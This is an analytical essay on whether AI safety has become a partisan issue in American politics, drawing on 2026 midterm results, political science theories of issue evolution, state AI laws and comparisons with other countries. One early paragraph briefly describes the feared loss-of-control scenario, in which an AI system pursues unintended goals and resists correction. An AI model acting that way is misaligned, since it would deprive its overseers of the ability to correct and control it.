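# AI Safety as a Partisan Political Issue

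## AI safety, and what makes an issue partisan

AI safety is work and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, especially catastrophic misuse and loss of human control. For years it was mainly a subject for specialists. By the American midterm elections of November 2026, it had its own donors and campaign committees, and some allies in Congress. Whether it is now a partisan issue between Democrats and Republicans depends on the evidence and on what "partisan" means, because people use the word in several ways.

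Misuse means that somebody uses a capable AI system to do damage they could not have done alone, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Loss of control would mean that a system more capable than its overseers pursues something they never intended, resists correction and cannot be brought back under control. People fear this because developers train modern AI systems by rewarding the outputs they want, rather than writing the behavior line by line, and only partly understand how the resulting systems work. A wrong lesson from training does limited harm if the system only answers questions, but developers increasingly build systems that act on their own for long stretches, with access to software tools and computer networks. "Catastrophic risk" covers mass death, societal collapse and permanent loss of control over AI systems. Experts disagree widely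 about how likely any of these outcomes is.

The people who hold this worry include academic researchers, employees of the companies that build the systems, and members of research and advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Safety. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave to the affiliated election committees. The people and groups concerned about AI safety do not all want the same thing. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI capabilities or to make sure that the most responsible developers stay in the lead.

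Most public complaints about AI concern issues other than AI safety. Worries about job loss are about AI that works as its makers intend. Parents worry about chatbots that their children already use. Complaints about bias are that a system treats some groups of people unfairly, for instance in hiring or lending. People who object to data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, mostly object to their power and water use, their noise, and the farmland they occupy. These objections would apply equally to a data center used only for weather forecasting.

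Gage also separates AI safety from a faction she calls the AI Populists, who think the problem is "who controls AI, not the technology". Both factions spend money against the industry's candidates, and a widely used campaign-finance tracker lists both as "pro-safety", which Gage thinks hides the difference. Safety campaigners have blurred the difference too. According to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew summary of a Politico investigation, the safety camp succeeded by turning an abstract fear of extinction into concerns about lost jobs, children's safety online and, above all, data centers.

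### The American rules

Most candidates for Congress face two elections. In a primary, a party's voters choose its nominee, and in November of an even-numbered year the nominees compete in the general election. (California holds a single primary for all candidates and the top two advance, so two Democrats can meet in November.) Where one party nearly always wins the general election, the primary usually decides who takes office, and a politician can lose office without any voter changing parties. In one bitter fight within the Republican Party, Utah Senate president Stuart Adams lost his June 2026 primary by 43 percent to 34 after championing an enormous AI data center north of the Great Salt Lake, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

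A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) describes the AI industry's main network, Leading the Future, as a central super PAC, one affiliate each for Democratic and Republican candidates, and a nonprofit that can run "issue ads" without disclosing its donors. Public First, on the safety side, also has an affiliate for each party. Support from either camp is therefore weak evidence of a candidate's party.

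Preemption occurs when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future's backers want one federal law to replace differing state rules on AI. According to Ynet, the industry's allies tried in 2025 to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. A senator's position on preemption may not reflect their position on AI safety. One senator might accept preemption in exchange for strict federal rules, and another might vote against it because they support states' rights, while caring little about AI.

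Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past debate, though a simple majority can then pass them. The same threshold can apply to starting debate. In early November 2026 senators were preparing to vote on whether to take up a bill that would make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they require. That motion needed 60 votes, Broadband Breakfast noted, and Republicans held 53 seats. Certain budget bills are exempt from the rule, which made a budget bill an attractive place to put the 2025 clause. The president can veto whatever passes, and Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to override him. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, and President Trump has already said that he plans to use the veto, according to Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026). If the parties divide cleanly on an issue, the usual result is no federal law, whichever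 party has the majority.

### A vocabulary for party conflict

In 1957 Anthony Downs modeled politics as a line from left to right, on which voters and parties are points and each voter chooses the nearest party. Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, argued that this model fits poorly with what is known about how large electorates respond to politics. Part of his objection was that many issues, such as corruption, have only one side that anyone campaigns for. Stokes called these valence issues. They tie a party to "some condition that is positively or negatively valued by the electorate", and voters decide who deserves the credit or blame. Position issues are those on which parties or voters want opposite outcomes, such as abortion.

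Whether AI safety is a valence issue or a position issue depends on how one phrases it. "AI should not cause mass death" is about as pure a valence issue as exists. "The government should forbid companies to train AI systems above a certain size" is a position issue, because plenty of people would oppose it. Van der Brug (2017), in *Issue Ownership*, the source of the Stokes quotation, thinks this problem is general. Everyone wants less crime, but left and right disagree on whether to reduce it by repression or by social work. Most Americans and Britons wanted peace and democracy but still split over invading Iraq. He recommends asking how polarized the positions on an issue are, and how salient it is, at a given moment, instead of sorting issues into two categories. That seems right for AI safety. The goal is so easy to agree on that agreement is nearly worthless as evidence, so any test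 for partisanship has to use a concrete policy.

Salience is how much weight voters or politicians give an issue when they make decisions, which is separate from their position on it. For example, someone can favor strict AI rules but vote based on the price of gas. Influential early studies of voting concluded that the electorate was unfamiliar with most issues or could not tell the parties' positions apart. Repass's *Issue Salience and Party Choice* used new data to modify that conclusion. One common way to measure salience is to ask people which problems matter most, without giving them a list.

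An issue is politicized when it moves from specialists and officials into open political conflict, whether or not the conflict follows party lines. According to van der Brug, a problem becomes a political issue only once somebody calls for government action on it. Domestic violence, for example, was a serious problem that people in many countries long treated as private. The Utah primary was an example of politicization without any division between the parties.

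Elite polarization is division by party among politicians, donors and party-aligned media, and mass polarization is the same division among ordinary voters. One group can be more divided than the other, and this may well be the case with AI.

The remaining term is issue ownership, a lasting public belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, defined it as a party's reputation for being "better able than other parties" to handle a national problem. He compared news reports, voters' accounts of the important problems, and votes in the presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. Candidates stressed different problems, and the problems on voters' minds helped predict the results even after accounting for the standard predictors of the vote. A party that owns an issue can therefore gain votes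 by drawing attention to it, without changing anyone's opinion.

Surveys usually measure issue ownership by asking which party would do a better job on an issue. Van der Brug points to research in which loyal partisans name their own party for almost everything, while other voters tend to name whichever party they agree with. He would rather ask which party treats the issue as important, because even people who dislike a party can answer that honestly. Egan, in *Partisan Priorities* (2013), keeps the "better job" question for the United States and finds that the answers reflect the priorities parties set. Van der Brug concedes that competence is a fairly straightforward notion where there are only two parties. For AI it makes sense to ask both questions, and to count a party's lead only where it exceeds the party's lead on other issues that year, because a party that has just won an election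 by a wide margin will seem to own a great many issues.

### Four checks

From these distinctions come four things to look for before calling an issue partisan.

1. Lawmakers vote by party. A reasonable threshold is that most Democrats vote against most Republicans, on more than one occasion, on bills that actually deal with the issue. When few such bills reach a vote, lists of sponsors and public statements have to serve, and they are weaker evidence, since a statement costs a politician less than a vote.
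2. Voters' views differ by party. The question should name a policy, and the gap should be one of direction. If three quarters of one party and just over half of the other favor something, the parties' voters differ in enthusiasm and are on the same side.
3. Voters credit one party with the issue, by the measures of ownership just described. Independents are the most useful people to ask.
4. Candidates campaign on opposite positions. One promises to do something and the opponent promises to prevent it. If both promise the same thing and each calls the other insincere, the contest is about competence and trust, which makes it a valence contest however ugly the ads.

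Lawmakers' votes and campaigns are evidence about elites, while voters' opinions and the credit they give each party are evidence about the public. An issue that passes all four tests is fully partisan. An issue as new as AI is more likely to pass only some of them, and the consequences depend on which. If voters credit one party with AI safety while both parties' lawmakers keep voting for the same bills, that party has an advantage and Congress can still legislate. If lawmakers split and voters do not, Congress is deadlocked, though voters might not mind a politician who breaks with the party.

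### When voters agree and their leaders divide

Politicians could split over dangerous AI even if Republican and Democratic voters hold much the same views about it. Something like this split appeared in the week of the midterms. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, endorsed her post. Trump had recently declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. His administration uses that term for AI in general, so he was backing AI development broadly and not necessarily the kind of AI Ansari wants to ban.

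In the imagined case, the check on campaigns shows a partisan divide and the check on voters' views does not, a pattern called elite polarization. The issue is partisan for the purpose of passing a law, because the people who control the 60 votes and the veto disagree, but it is not partisan among the electorate. People who argue about whether AI safety "has become partisan" are often relying on different checks, and each may be reading theirs correctly.

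The events of 2026 fit the imagined case less neatly. Establishing elite polarization requires showing that most of each party's lawmakers have lined up on opposing sides, and the positions of two progressives and a president are not enough to show that. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has introduced a bill to make AI developers liable for harm. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on a scorecard that rates every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and the average Republican and the average Democrat score close together on both safety and regulation. Trump also spent the summer at odds with much of his own side over data centers. Levy (2026) reported in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that he kept defending them while politicians of both parties distanced themselves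 from them.

The agreement among voters deserves the same suspicion because it hasn't been tested. Nearly everyone will say yes if pollsters ask whether AI should be safe, but that doesn't show whether they would support a pause or a licensing system. And where voters pay little attention to the issue, many have probably never noticed what their own party's leaders think about it.

### When a candidate wins on power bills

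Three campaigns for governor are real examples of the other hard case. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, beat Governor Greg Abbott by 57 percent to 41 after campaigning for a moratorium on new data centers, stricter rules on their water and power use, and an end to their tax breaks. Amy Acton won in Ohio on a plan to halt new data centers unless they paid their full utility costs, hired union workers and were built on former industrial land instead of farms. Keisha Lance Bottoms won in Georgia on a statewide pause to study data centers' effects on bills, water and communities. Scripps News interprets all three results as a response to power bills. In KJZZ's *Anger over energy costs, data centers may have propelled several Arizona Democrats* (2026), the director of a group that knocked on more than 90,000 doors in Arizona says a large share of voters believe they are subsidizing the energy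 that data centers use. The group mobilizes voters and is hardly neutral, but the complaint matches what the candidates promised to fix.

On this evidence, AI safety has not become partisan in these states. If Acton got everything on her list, the new data center would cover its own costs, employ union members and stand on the site of a closed factory. A company could still train a dangerous AI system there, with no more testing or oversight than before. Meeting her demands would satisfy a voter worried about electricity bills but do nothing for one worried about losing control of AI.

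A long national halt to data center construction could slow AI development, because training the most capable systems takes enormous amounts of computing power. A pause in one state would probably have much less effect, since companies can build in the next state. In either case the slowdown would be a side effect, and a lawmaker who wanted only lower utility bills would have no reason to defend it once those bills came down.

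The limited survey evidence suggests that most opponents of data centers object to the facilities themselves rather than to AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes its writers' own August 2026 survey, in which people explained their opposition in their own words. Only 13 percent of respondents voiced a broad distrust of AI or its industry, while 28 percent named the environment. In Congress, data centers are the only one of the five subjects in Newsweek's scorecard on which a member's party predicts the member's stance. That lawmakers divide by party on data centers but not on safety indicates that the two are separate issues.

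Even for data centers, the check on campaigns is less clear than the results suggest. In September Abbott, who had once wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", ordered state regulators to stop issuing data center permits until they had finished an audit of the grid. Hinojosa called it an "election year pause". By then the two candidates were competing for ownership of the issue, arguing less about whether to restrain data centers than about which of them meant it. The winners also disagreed on what they were against. The Atlantic's Rogé Karma, quoted at length in *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026) on the conservative blog Hot Air, found that some candidates objected to rising power bills, others to secret deals or tax breaks, and that the proposed moratoriums differed in length and in the conditions for lifting them.

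Some of the evidence from election night is inconclusive. In the most widely circulated figure, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The pollsters combined AI and data centers in one item, so it is impossible to tell how many of those voters were thinking about their electricity. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work for an AI safety organization and might have been tempted to claim the result, say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional elections, since more voters cited corruption and the cost of living.

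The two issues could still merge. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, made opposition to data centers central to his campaign, and he wants an independent technical agency to oversee advanced AI, with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. Some people who voted for him because they opposed a proposed data center will have helped elect a supporter of federal AI oversight. If enough winning candidates take both positions, and voters come to think of Democrats simply as the party that stands up to AI, Democrats could gain ownership of AI safety without having fought an election on it.

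## How new issues become partisan

Merging with the fight over data centers is only one way AI safety could become partisan. Political scientists disagree about who usually starts the process: party leaders, organized groups, or outsiders who enter a debate among specialists. The answer affects what to watch for with AI safety and whether anyone could still prevent a partisan split.

### Voters who follow their leaders

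John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* assumes that most people have no time to study most political issues. In his model, a person first has to receive a message, which depends on how closely they follow politics. They then accept or reject it, mostly according to whether it comes from their own side. They answer poll questions from whichever accepted messages come to mind. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they then accept it. People who ignore politics would accept almost any message but hear very few, while people who follow it closely hear nearly all of them but reject those from the other party.

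According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, when leaders agree, support for their position rises with political knowledge, which Zaller calls the mainstream effect. When leaders disagree, the best-informed partisans end up furthest apart, which is the polarization effect. His chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects* opens with a case of agreement from 1971, when President Nixon broke sharply with his administration's policy by announcing wage and price controls, and commentators across the political spectrum immediately praised the decision.

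If party leaders are causing voters to divide over AI, the gap should appear first among people who follow politics closely. Polls that report only averages for Democrats and Republicans could miss it for some time.

Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, went back to the theory with a 2008 survey of registered voters. On issue after issue, including global warming and handguns, the party gap was widest among the best informed. Within the most knowledgeable quarter, 63 percent of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11 percent of those who wanted to stay. It's hard to think of a line of reasoning that leads from Iraq to the climate, so people probably took both opinions from the same leaders. (Zaller grants that a single survey cannot rule out other explanations.)

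Zaller also retracted much of his earlier argument. His 1992 book gave science-minded experts the leading role in working out each party's new policies, but he now thinks interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians matter more. He also concedes that leaders often follow the public, or their guess about what it will want later. President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls didn't show that they felt so strongly. Zaller also cites Gabriel Lenz's finding, the most awkward for his theory, that partisans adopt their leaders' opinions but give them little weight when choosing candidates. A party gap in polls about AI rules could therefore open quickly and still affect so few votes that a politician could ignore it.

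### The slow sorting of voters

An issue changes politics more deeply when it affects which party people belong to. Carmines and Stimson (1986) traced this process for racial desegregation in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*. They propose that politicians of the two parties first move apart on the issue. Voters then have to notice the difference and care about it enough to like one party more and the other less. People start to change parties only after that, and much of the later change comes from young voters replacing old ones.

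Scores for every member of Congress on desegregation votes from 1945 to 1980 show the parties changing positions on race. At the start, Republicans were the more liberal party on race because so many Democrats were southerners. The Senate parties began to move in 1959, and by the end of the period they had swapped places. Voters' views of the parties changed later. In 1960, a national survey asked which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing. About 23 percent named the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans, and 56 percent saw no difference. A clear majority came to see the Democrats as the more liberal party only around 1964. At about the same time, racial liberals and racial conservatives began to differ in how warmly they felt toward the parties in general.

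Carmines and Stimson think the sequence applies to other issues and other countries. But they chose race because it was the issue most likely to show a realignment, so it is weak evidence of what usually happens. They also say that most issues are dormant most of the time, and that many that suddenly become relevant to elections lose that relevance just as quickly. Adams later added a second case in *Abortion*, using the model to argue that abortion had transformed both parties.

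On this account, AI safety has barely begun to become partisan. If the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress hold similar positions, as the scorecard in Newsweek indicated, voters have no party difference to notice. On desegregation, it took about five years after the first shift in the Senate for the public to generally recognize that the parties differed. Partisan media might shorten that delay now, but voters would still have to care about AI safety.

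### Groups that choose the candidates

Neither account explains why the politicians move in the first place. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) argues that organized groups make them move. It treats a party as a coalition of interest groups and activists who each want something specific from government. These groups concentrate on nominations because picking a candidate who already agrees with them is easier than monitoring an independent politician afterwards.

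A model of a three-member legislature shows why such coalitions form. Each member sponsors a bill that would bring the sponsor a gain of 3 and each of the others a loss of 1. If the members vote on each bill separately, all three bills fail and nobody gains anything. But if two members support each other's bills and vote down the third, each gains 3 from their own bill and loses 1 from their partner's, for a net gain of 2, while the excluded member loses 2. Each partner votes for a bill that they would otherwise have opposed. Bawn and colleagues apply this model to groups that agree on a nominee. In the same way, a labor union or a church organization could end up defending a position on AI that it had never thought about.

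Bawn and colleagues illustrate their theory with a story. In a country without parties, shepherds who want a wool tariff join with teachers, coffee growers and clergy to elect a president. The clergy get a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. The saloon keepers, who had ignored politics until then, recruit the teachers and the coffee growers into a rival party. After some years, everyone sees the two bundles of demands as natural philosophies, one conservative and one liberal. This is possible because most voters don't follow tariff policy. Bawn and colleagues call the area of policy that voters don't monitor the "electoral blind spot", and they think parties work to keep it large.

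The saloon keepers chose the party that the clergy were not in. AI companies that dislike safety rules would have a similar reason to join whichever party the safety campaigners had not joined. So far, however, both camps have funded affiliates in both parties. As long as they keep doing so, this mechanism will cause more fights within the parties than between them. The details of AI rules, such as how much computing power should trigger a safety test, also fall well inside the blind spot, so organized groups have a lot of freedom whichever approach they take.

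Groups may well not have this much control. McCarty and Schickler (2018) contrast the theory with the older view of Anthony Downs and John Aldrich, in which officeholders run the party and groups are among those they have to please. If the older view is right, a president with strong opinions about AI could set the party's position without waiting for any coalition. Bawn and colleagues admit that it's hard to find a test that decides between the two views.

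### When specialists lose control of an issue

Before an issue becomes partisan, somebody usually has to bring it out of a small circle of officials, companies and experts. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for a book that became influential, describes how such circles form and collapse. Public enthusiasm for a new technology lets its promoters build friendly institutions, which can go undisturbed for decades. When the technology's public image worsens, opponents find a committee or a level of government that will listen to them, and policy changes fast. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to be too cheap to meter, but twenty years later they thought it was dangerous and somehow devious. Pesticides and tobacco followed the same pattern. *Nuclear Energy* (2006) applied the model to fifty years of British nuclear power and found some support for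 it, along with weaknesses.

This account explains how an issue becomes politicized, and AI fits it well. AI was first seen as progress, then its critics found receptive state legislatures and county boards, and the industry could no longer operate quietly. Whether the parties then divide depends on what the people newly involved want and who their allies are. The best direct evidence on that comes from the states, which were passing AI laws before most voters had heard of chatbots.

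### Early AI laws in the states

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied American states between 2019 and 2022. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. They also examined the hearings, speeches and votes behind AI regulations that passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

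Respondents to the survey broadly agreed that AI needed attention. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Ninety-six percent wanted AI carefully managed. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans chose the statement that the social and ethical risks were a major concern over the statement that those risks would be easy enough to address. Forty-five percent of all respondents supported making companies assess the risks of certain AI products, again with no significant partisan difference.

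The parties disagreed about who should manage AI. Two thirds of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred government monitoring without formal rules. They were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own AI expertise. Opinions about particular uses of AI followed older partisan disagreements. On police use, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65 and 29 percent. Self-driving cars, which neither party had adopted as a cause, worried 28 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans.

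Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so a gap of six points could easily be due to chance. Gaps of thirty points are harder to dismiss, although legislators who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in it.

#### Four laws

In 2019, Idaho passed a law on software that estimates whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, first wanted to require proof that such tools were free of bias. Opponents denied that the bias existed, and a representative of the state's criminal defense lawyers said the real injustice was the bail system itself. Chaney and his allies then argued instead that the public should be allowed to inspect the software because nobody could see how it weighed its factors. The amended bill dropped the bias requirement and passed unanimously, with help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group of bail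 insurers, which lose business when courts release defendants without bail.

A 2019 Illinois law required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. It went through committee without debate and passed with votes from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview to report applicants' race and ethnicity. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, argued for it as a modest step. A small bloc of Republicans still voted against it, some calling the reporting an unacceptable burden on small businesses.

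The sharpest contrast is between two Colorado bills. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill restricted facial recognition, pausing new purchases by police and public schools. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it. It won votes from Republicans, including some who had vocally opposed the insurance bill.

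#### What set the parties against each other

Jacobson and colleagues identify four partisan triggers. The first is how people define the problem. Legislators united around concerns about secrecy and privacy but split over racial bias. The second is the policy tool, since Republicans could accept notices and disclosure more easily than formal regulation. The third is which stakeholders take part. Business customers of AI, such as insurers, could rally Republicans against a bill, while academics or an industry threatened by AI could move them toward supporting one. The fourth is the policy subsystem that an issue joins, meaning the established committees, groups and habits that deal with an area such as policing or insurance.

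AI could plausibly belong to many subsystems, so advocates had some choice about where to place it. Jacobson and colleagues call making that choice "subsystem shopping". The advocate changes what kind of issue it is, rather than taking the same case to a friendlier court or committee. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Medicaid decisions that had relied on an algorithm. Legislators who had resisted a bill about criminal defendants became interested, because the subject was now the government's use of machines on citizens in general. In Colorado, covering schools as well as police had a similar effect.

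Jacobson and colleagues also caution that unanimous votes may not reflect real agreement. Some Republicans may have accepted notice requirements because these implicitly approved the use of AI and headed off stricter rules, while Democrats may have voted for the same requirements as a first step toward those rules. The researchers call this a pseudo-consensus and expect it to weaken as the proposals get stronger. They believe cooperation has been getting harder since 2022, as developers coordinate their lobbying more and AI becomes tied to issues on which the parties already have positions.

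Four cases can't show which trigger matters most. The two Colorado bills differed at once in sector, witnesses and the problem under discussion. The facial recognition law was a fairly hard form of regulation, so hard regulation doesn't by itself doom a bill. Idaho's legislature was so heavily Republican that unanimity there is weaker evidence of cooperation than it would be elsewhere. The study includes only bills that passed, so it misses any that partisan conflict killed and probably makes cooperation look more common than it was.

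The main limitation for AI safety is that none of the laws dealt with catastrophic risk and the survey didn't ask about it. The triggers also give mixed predictions for AI safety. Loss of control is a new problem that neither party has an old position on, and academics are prominent among those who warn about it. Those conditions favored cooperation in the states. But licensing, mandatory testing and a pause are all hard regulation, and a new federal safety agency would need the same government expertise that Republican legislators were reluctant to fund. Both parties care about defense, but the thirty-six-point gap on autonomous weapons suggests that moving AI safety into national security wouldn't entirely avoid partisanship.

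### Guns, climate and the ozone layer

Older issues show what happened after the early stage. In *Elite-level issue dynamics*, Lee and Schutte followed five issues, including guns and the environment, through votes in the House of Representatives from 1971 to 2008. They point out that scholars often take growing partisanship as proof of one theory when several theories predict it. It also matters whether an issue keeps its own pattern of supporters and opponents or merges with the general conflict between the parties, so that a member's votes on taxes predict their votes on guns.

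Gun control became partisan mainly through an organized group, the National Rifle Association. The Gun Control Act of 1968 had support from both parties. At the association's 1977 annual meeting in Cincinnati, activists ousted leaders who had stressed hunting and marksmanship, and turned the organization toward fighting gun laws. In 1980 it endorsed Ronald Reagan, its first endorsement of a presidential candidate. Still, the parties divided slowly. When the House voted 216 to 214 to ban assault weapons in 1994, 77 Democrats opposed the ban and 38 Republicans supported it. The association's strength came from members who cared intensely about this one issue and voted on it, including in primaries.

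The AI industry has money, but it does not yet have a mass following of voters like the one the gun lobby had. Although hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, a law requiring safety tests for future systems would not take away anything they own. The industry could still build such a following among people whose businesses or friendships depend on AI, and a rule that removed a popular product would help it do so.

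The theories of group pressure and voter cues both seem to apply to climate change. In 2008 Barack Obama and John McCain both campaigned for a cap on greenhouse gases with tradable permits, but in the survey Zaller used, from the same year, Democrats and Republicans already disagreed about government action on warming, and the best informed disagreed most. In June 2009 a bill to create such a system passed the House by 219 to 212, with eight Republican votes. Fossil fuel companies and conservative activist groups campaigned hard against it. The next year Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary runoff by more than forty points. Other Republicans could see his defeat as a warning against supporting climate legislation, although he had annoyed conservatives on other subjects too.

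As a political issue, AI resembles climate change more than guns. In both cases, strict rules would impose large costs on a rich industry, the worst harm is in the future, and voters rely on others to tell them how serious that harm is. The biggest difference is that oil and coal interests had long been allied with one party, particularly in the states that produce the fuel, while AI developers are concentrated in California and donate to both parties. Their donations to both parties are a recent practice, which they could abandon in a single election cycle.

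The ozone layer shows how an environmental danger can avoid becoming a partisan issue. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy this layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the science for years, but in 1986 DuPont, the largest of them, endorsed international limits. The Reagan administration signed the Montreal Protocol the following year, over the objections of some of its own officials, and the Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0. In 1995 Tom DeLay, then the House Republican whip, tried to make the issue partisan with a bill to repeal the American ban on the chemicals, but the bill made no progress. No major industry wanted to reopen the question, so voters heard much the same message from both parties, as in Zaller's mainstream effect.

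The history of the Montreal Protocol also suggests that the industry's position mattered more than the subject in determining whether the parties divided. In 2022 the Senate approved an amendment to the treaty that cuts the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which strongly warm the climate and had replaced the ozone-depleting gases the treaty first restricted. American manufacturers had alternatives to sell and wanted the amendment. It passed 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor, at a time when the parties were almost completely divided on most climate policy.

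As in the ozone case, AI has only a few major producers, who could reach an agreement. But DuPont could sell its customers a different refrigerant, while nobody can sell a harmless substitute for a more capable AI system. The leading AI developers also support opposing campaigns, as Anthropic's donations show. Modest requirements such as testing and incident reports may resemble the ozone case, because a large company can comply and keep selling. A pause would cost the industry far more, so climate is a better comparison.

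### Does having two parties make a split unavoidable?

Some people who follow AI politics think the parties are certain to split over AI safety once enough voters care about it. With only two serious parties, they argue, a new one can't form around a new concern. Instead, one existing party takes up the issue, and the other gains by opposing whatever the first proposes. People who accept this argument often conclude that advocates should avoid drawing public attention to AI safety for as long as possible.

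Not every issue that draws intense public attention in the United States becomes partisan. Baumgartner and Jones planned a chapter on "politics without opponents" about two exceptions, drug abuse and child abuse. Both have stayed valence issues, on which nearly everyone shares the same goal, although the remedies for drug abuse range from treatment to prison. A split over remedies is more likely for AI, though not certain, because the technology has many respectable defenders who expect it to bring medical discoveries and economic growth.

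Britain is a useful but imperfect comparison with America. Its voting system favors large parties, and only Labour and the Conservatives have led a government since the Second World War. But smaller parties are much stronger than in America, and the big two won only 57 percent of the vote between them in 2024. The Conservatives hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and set up a government institute to test advanced models, but held back from binding rules. Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto, so the parties had a policy difference that could have become a partisan conflict.

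Contrary to expectation, parliamentarians from several parties are pressing the Labour government to regulate AI. Labour had promised a bill but still not introduced it by September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both chambers, called for AI legislation. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, had by then persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful systems. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defense secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister.

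This shows that AI safety can attract cross-party support under a voting system that favors two parties. It doesn't refute the claim about high salience, because AI was a minor subject in the 2024 election. Cross-party support also hasn't produced a law. A British government with a solid majority in the House of Commons can pass a bill without the opposition's support, so the obstacle has been the government's unwillingness to act.

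Climate policy is a better test, since British voters have at times cared a great deal about it. The Climate Change Act of 2008 passed its final Commons vote by 463 to 3, and a Conservative government tightened its target to net zero emissions in 2019. The agreement between the two main parties lasted through years of protests and heavy news coverage, while American parties fought over the same science. It ended in October 2025, when the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act. By then Reform UK, a newer party to the right of the Conservatives, was leading in the polls and campaigning against net zero. Competition from a third party seems to have helped end the agreement.

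Coalition government does not guarantee that an issue will stay nonpartisan. Germany's parties converged on phasing out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Angela Merkel's center-right coalition reversed its own policy, and the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close the country's reactors by 2022. In 2023, the Greens and the Free Democrats fought publicly over a law to phase out new oil and gas boilers, even though they were governing together. Both issues were highly salient, but the reactor vote followed a disaster that had changed most parties' calculations at once, while the boiler law would have imposed costs on millions of homeowners.

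The same German coalition argued about AI mostly in private. In late 2023 Germany joined France and Italy in resisting binding European rules for the general-purpose models that underlie chatbots. The Free Democrats, who held the digital and justice ministries, had doubts about the EU's AI Act until the last weeks. The government then accepted a compromise, and in March 2024 the European Parliament, where no party comes close to a majority, approved the act by 523 votes to 46. Few voters were following the issue, so the episode does not show whether the compromise would have survived an election fought over AI.

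## Where the American parties stand on AI safety

American presidents have disagreed about AI safety far more openly than lawmakers have, partly because a president can act on the subject alone. Congress has held very few votes that show where the parties stand, so most of the evidence comes from executive orders, votes on state bills and politicians' statements.

### Biden's order and its repeal

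On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. The order also covered discrimination in housing, hiring and criminal justice. Republicans attacked the order as a whole. Their 2024 platform promised to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and Trump revoked it within hours of returning to office on January 20, 2025.

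When the platform was written, "safety" often meant the filters that stop chatbots from producing hate speech or falsehoods, and the platform's complaint had little to do with pathogens or loss of control. Axios' 2024 article *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes how people on the right came to see those filters as political correctness, and how Elon Musk tried to redefine AI safety as removing them. A Republican could therefore denounce "AI safety" without having a view on catastrophic risk. The new administration's objection soon became broader. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

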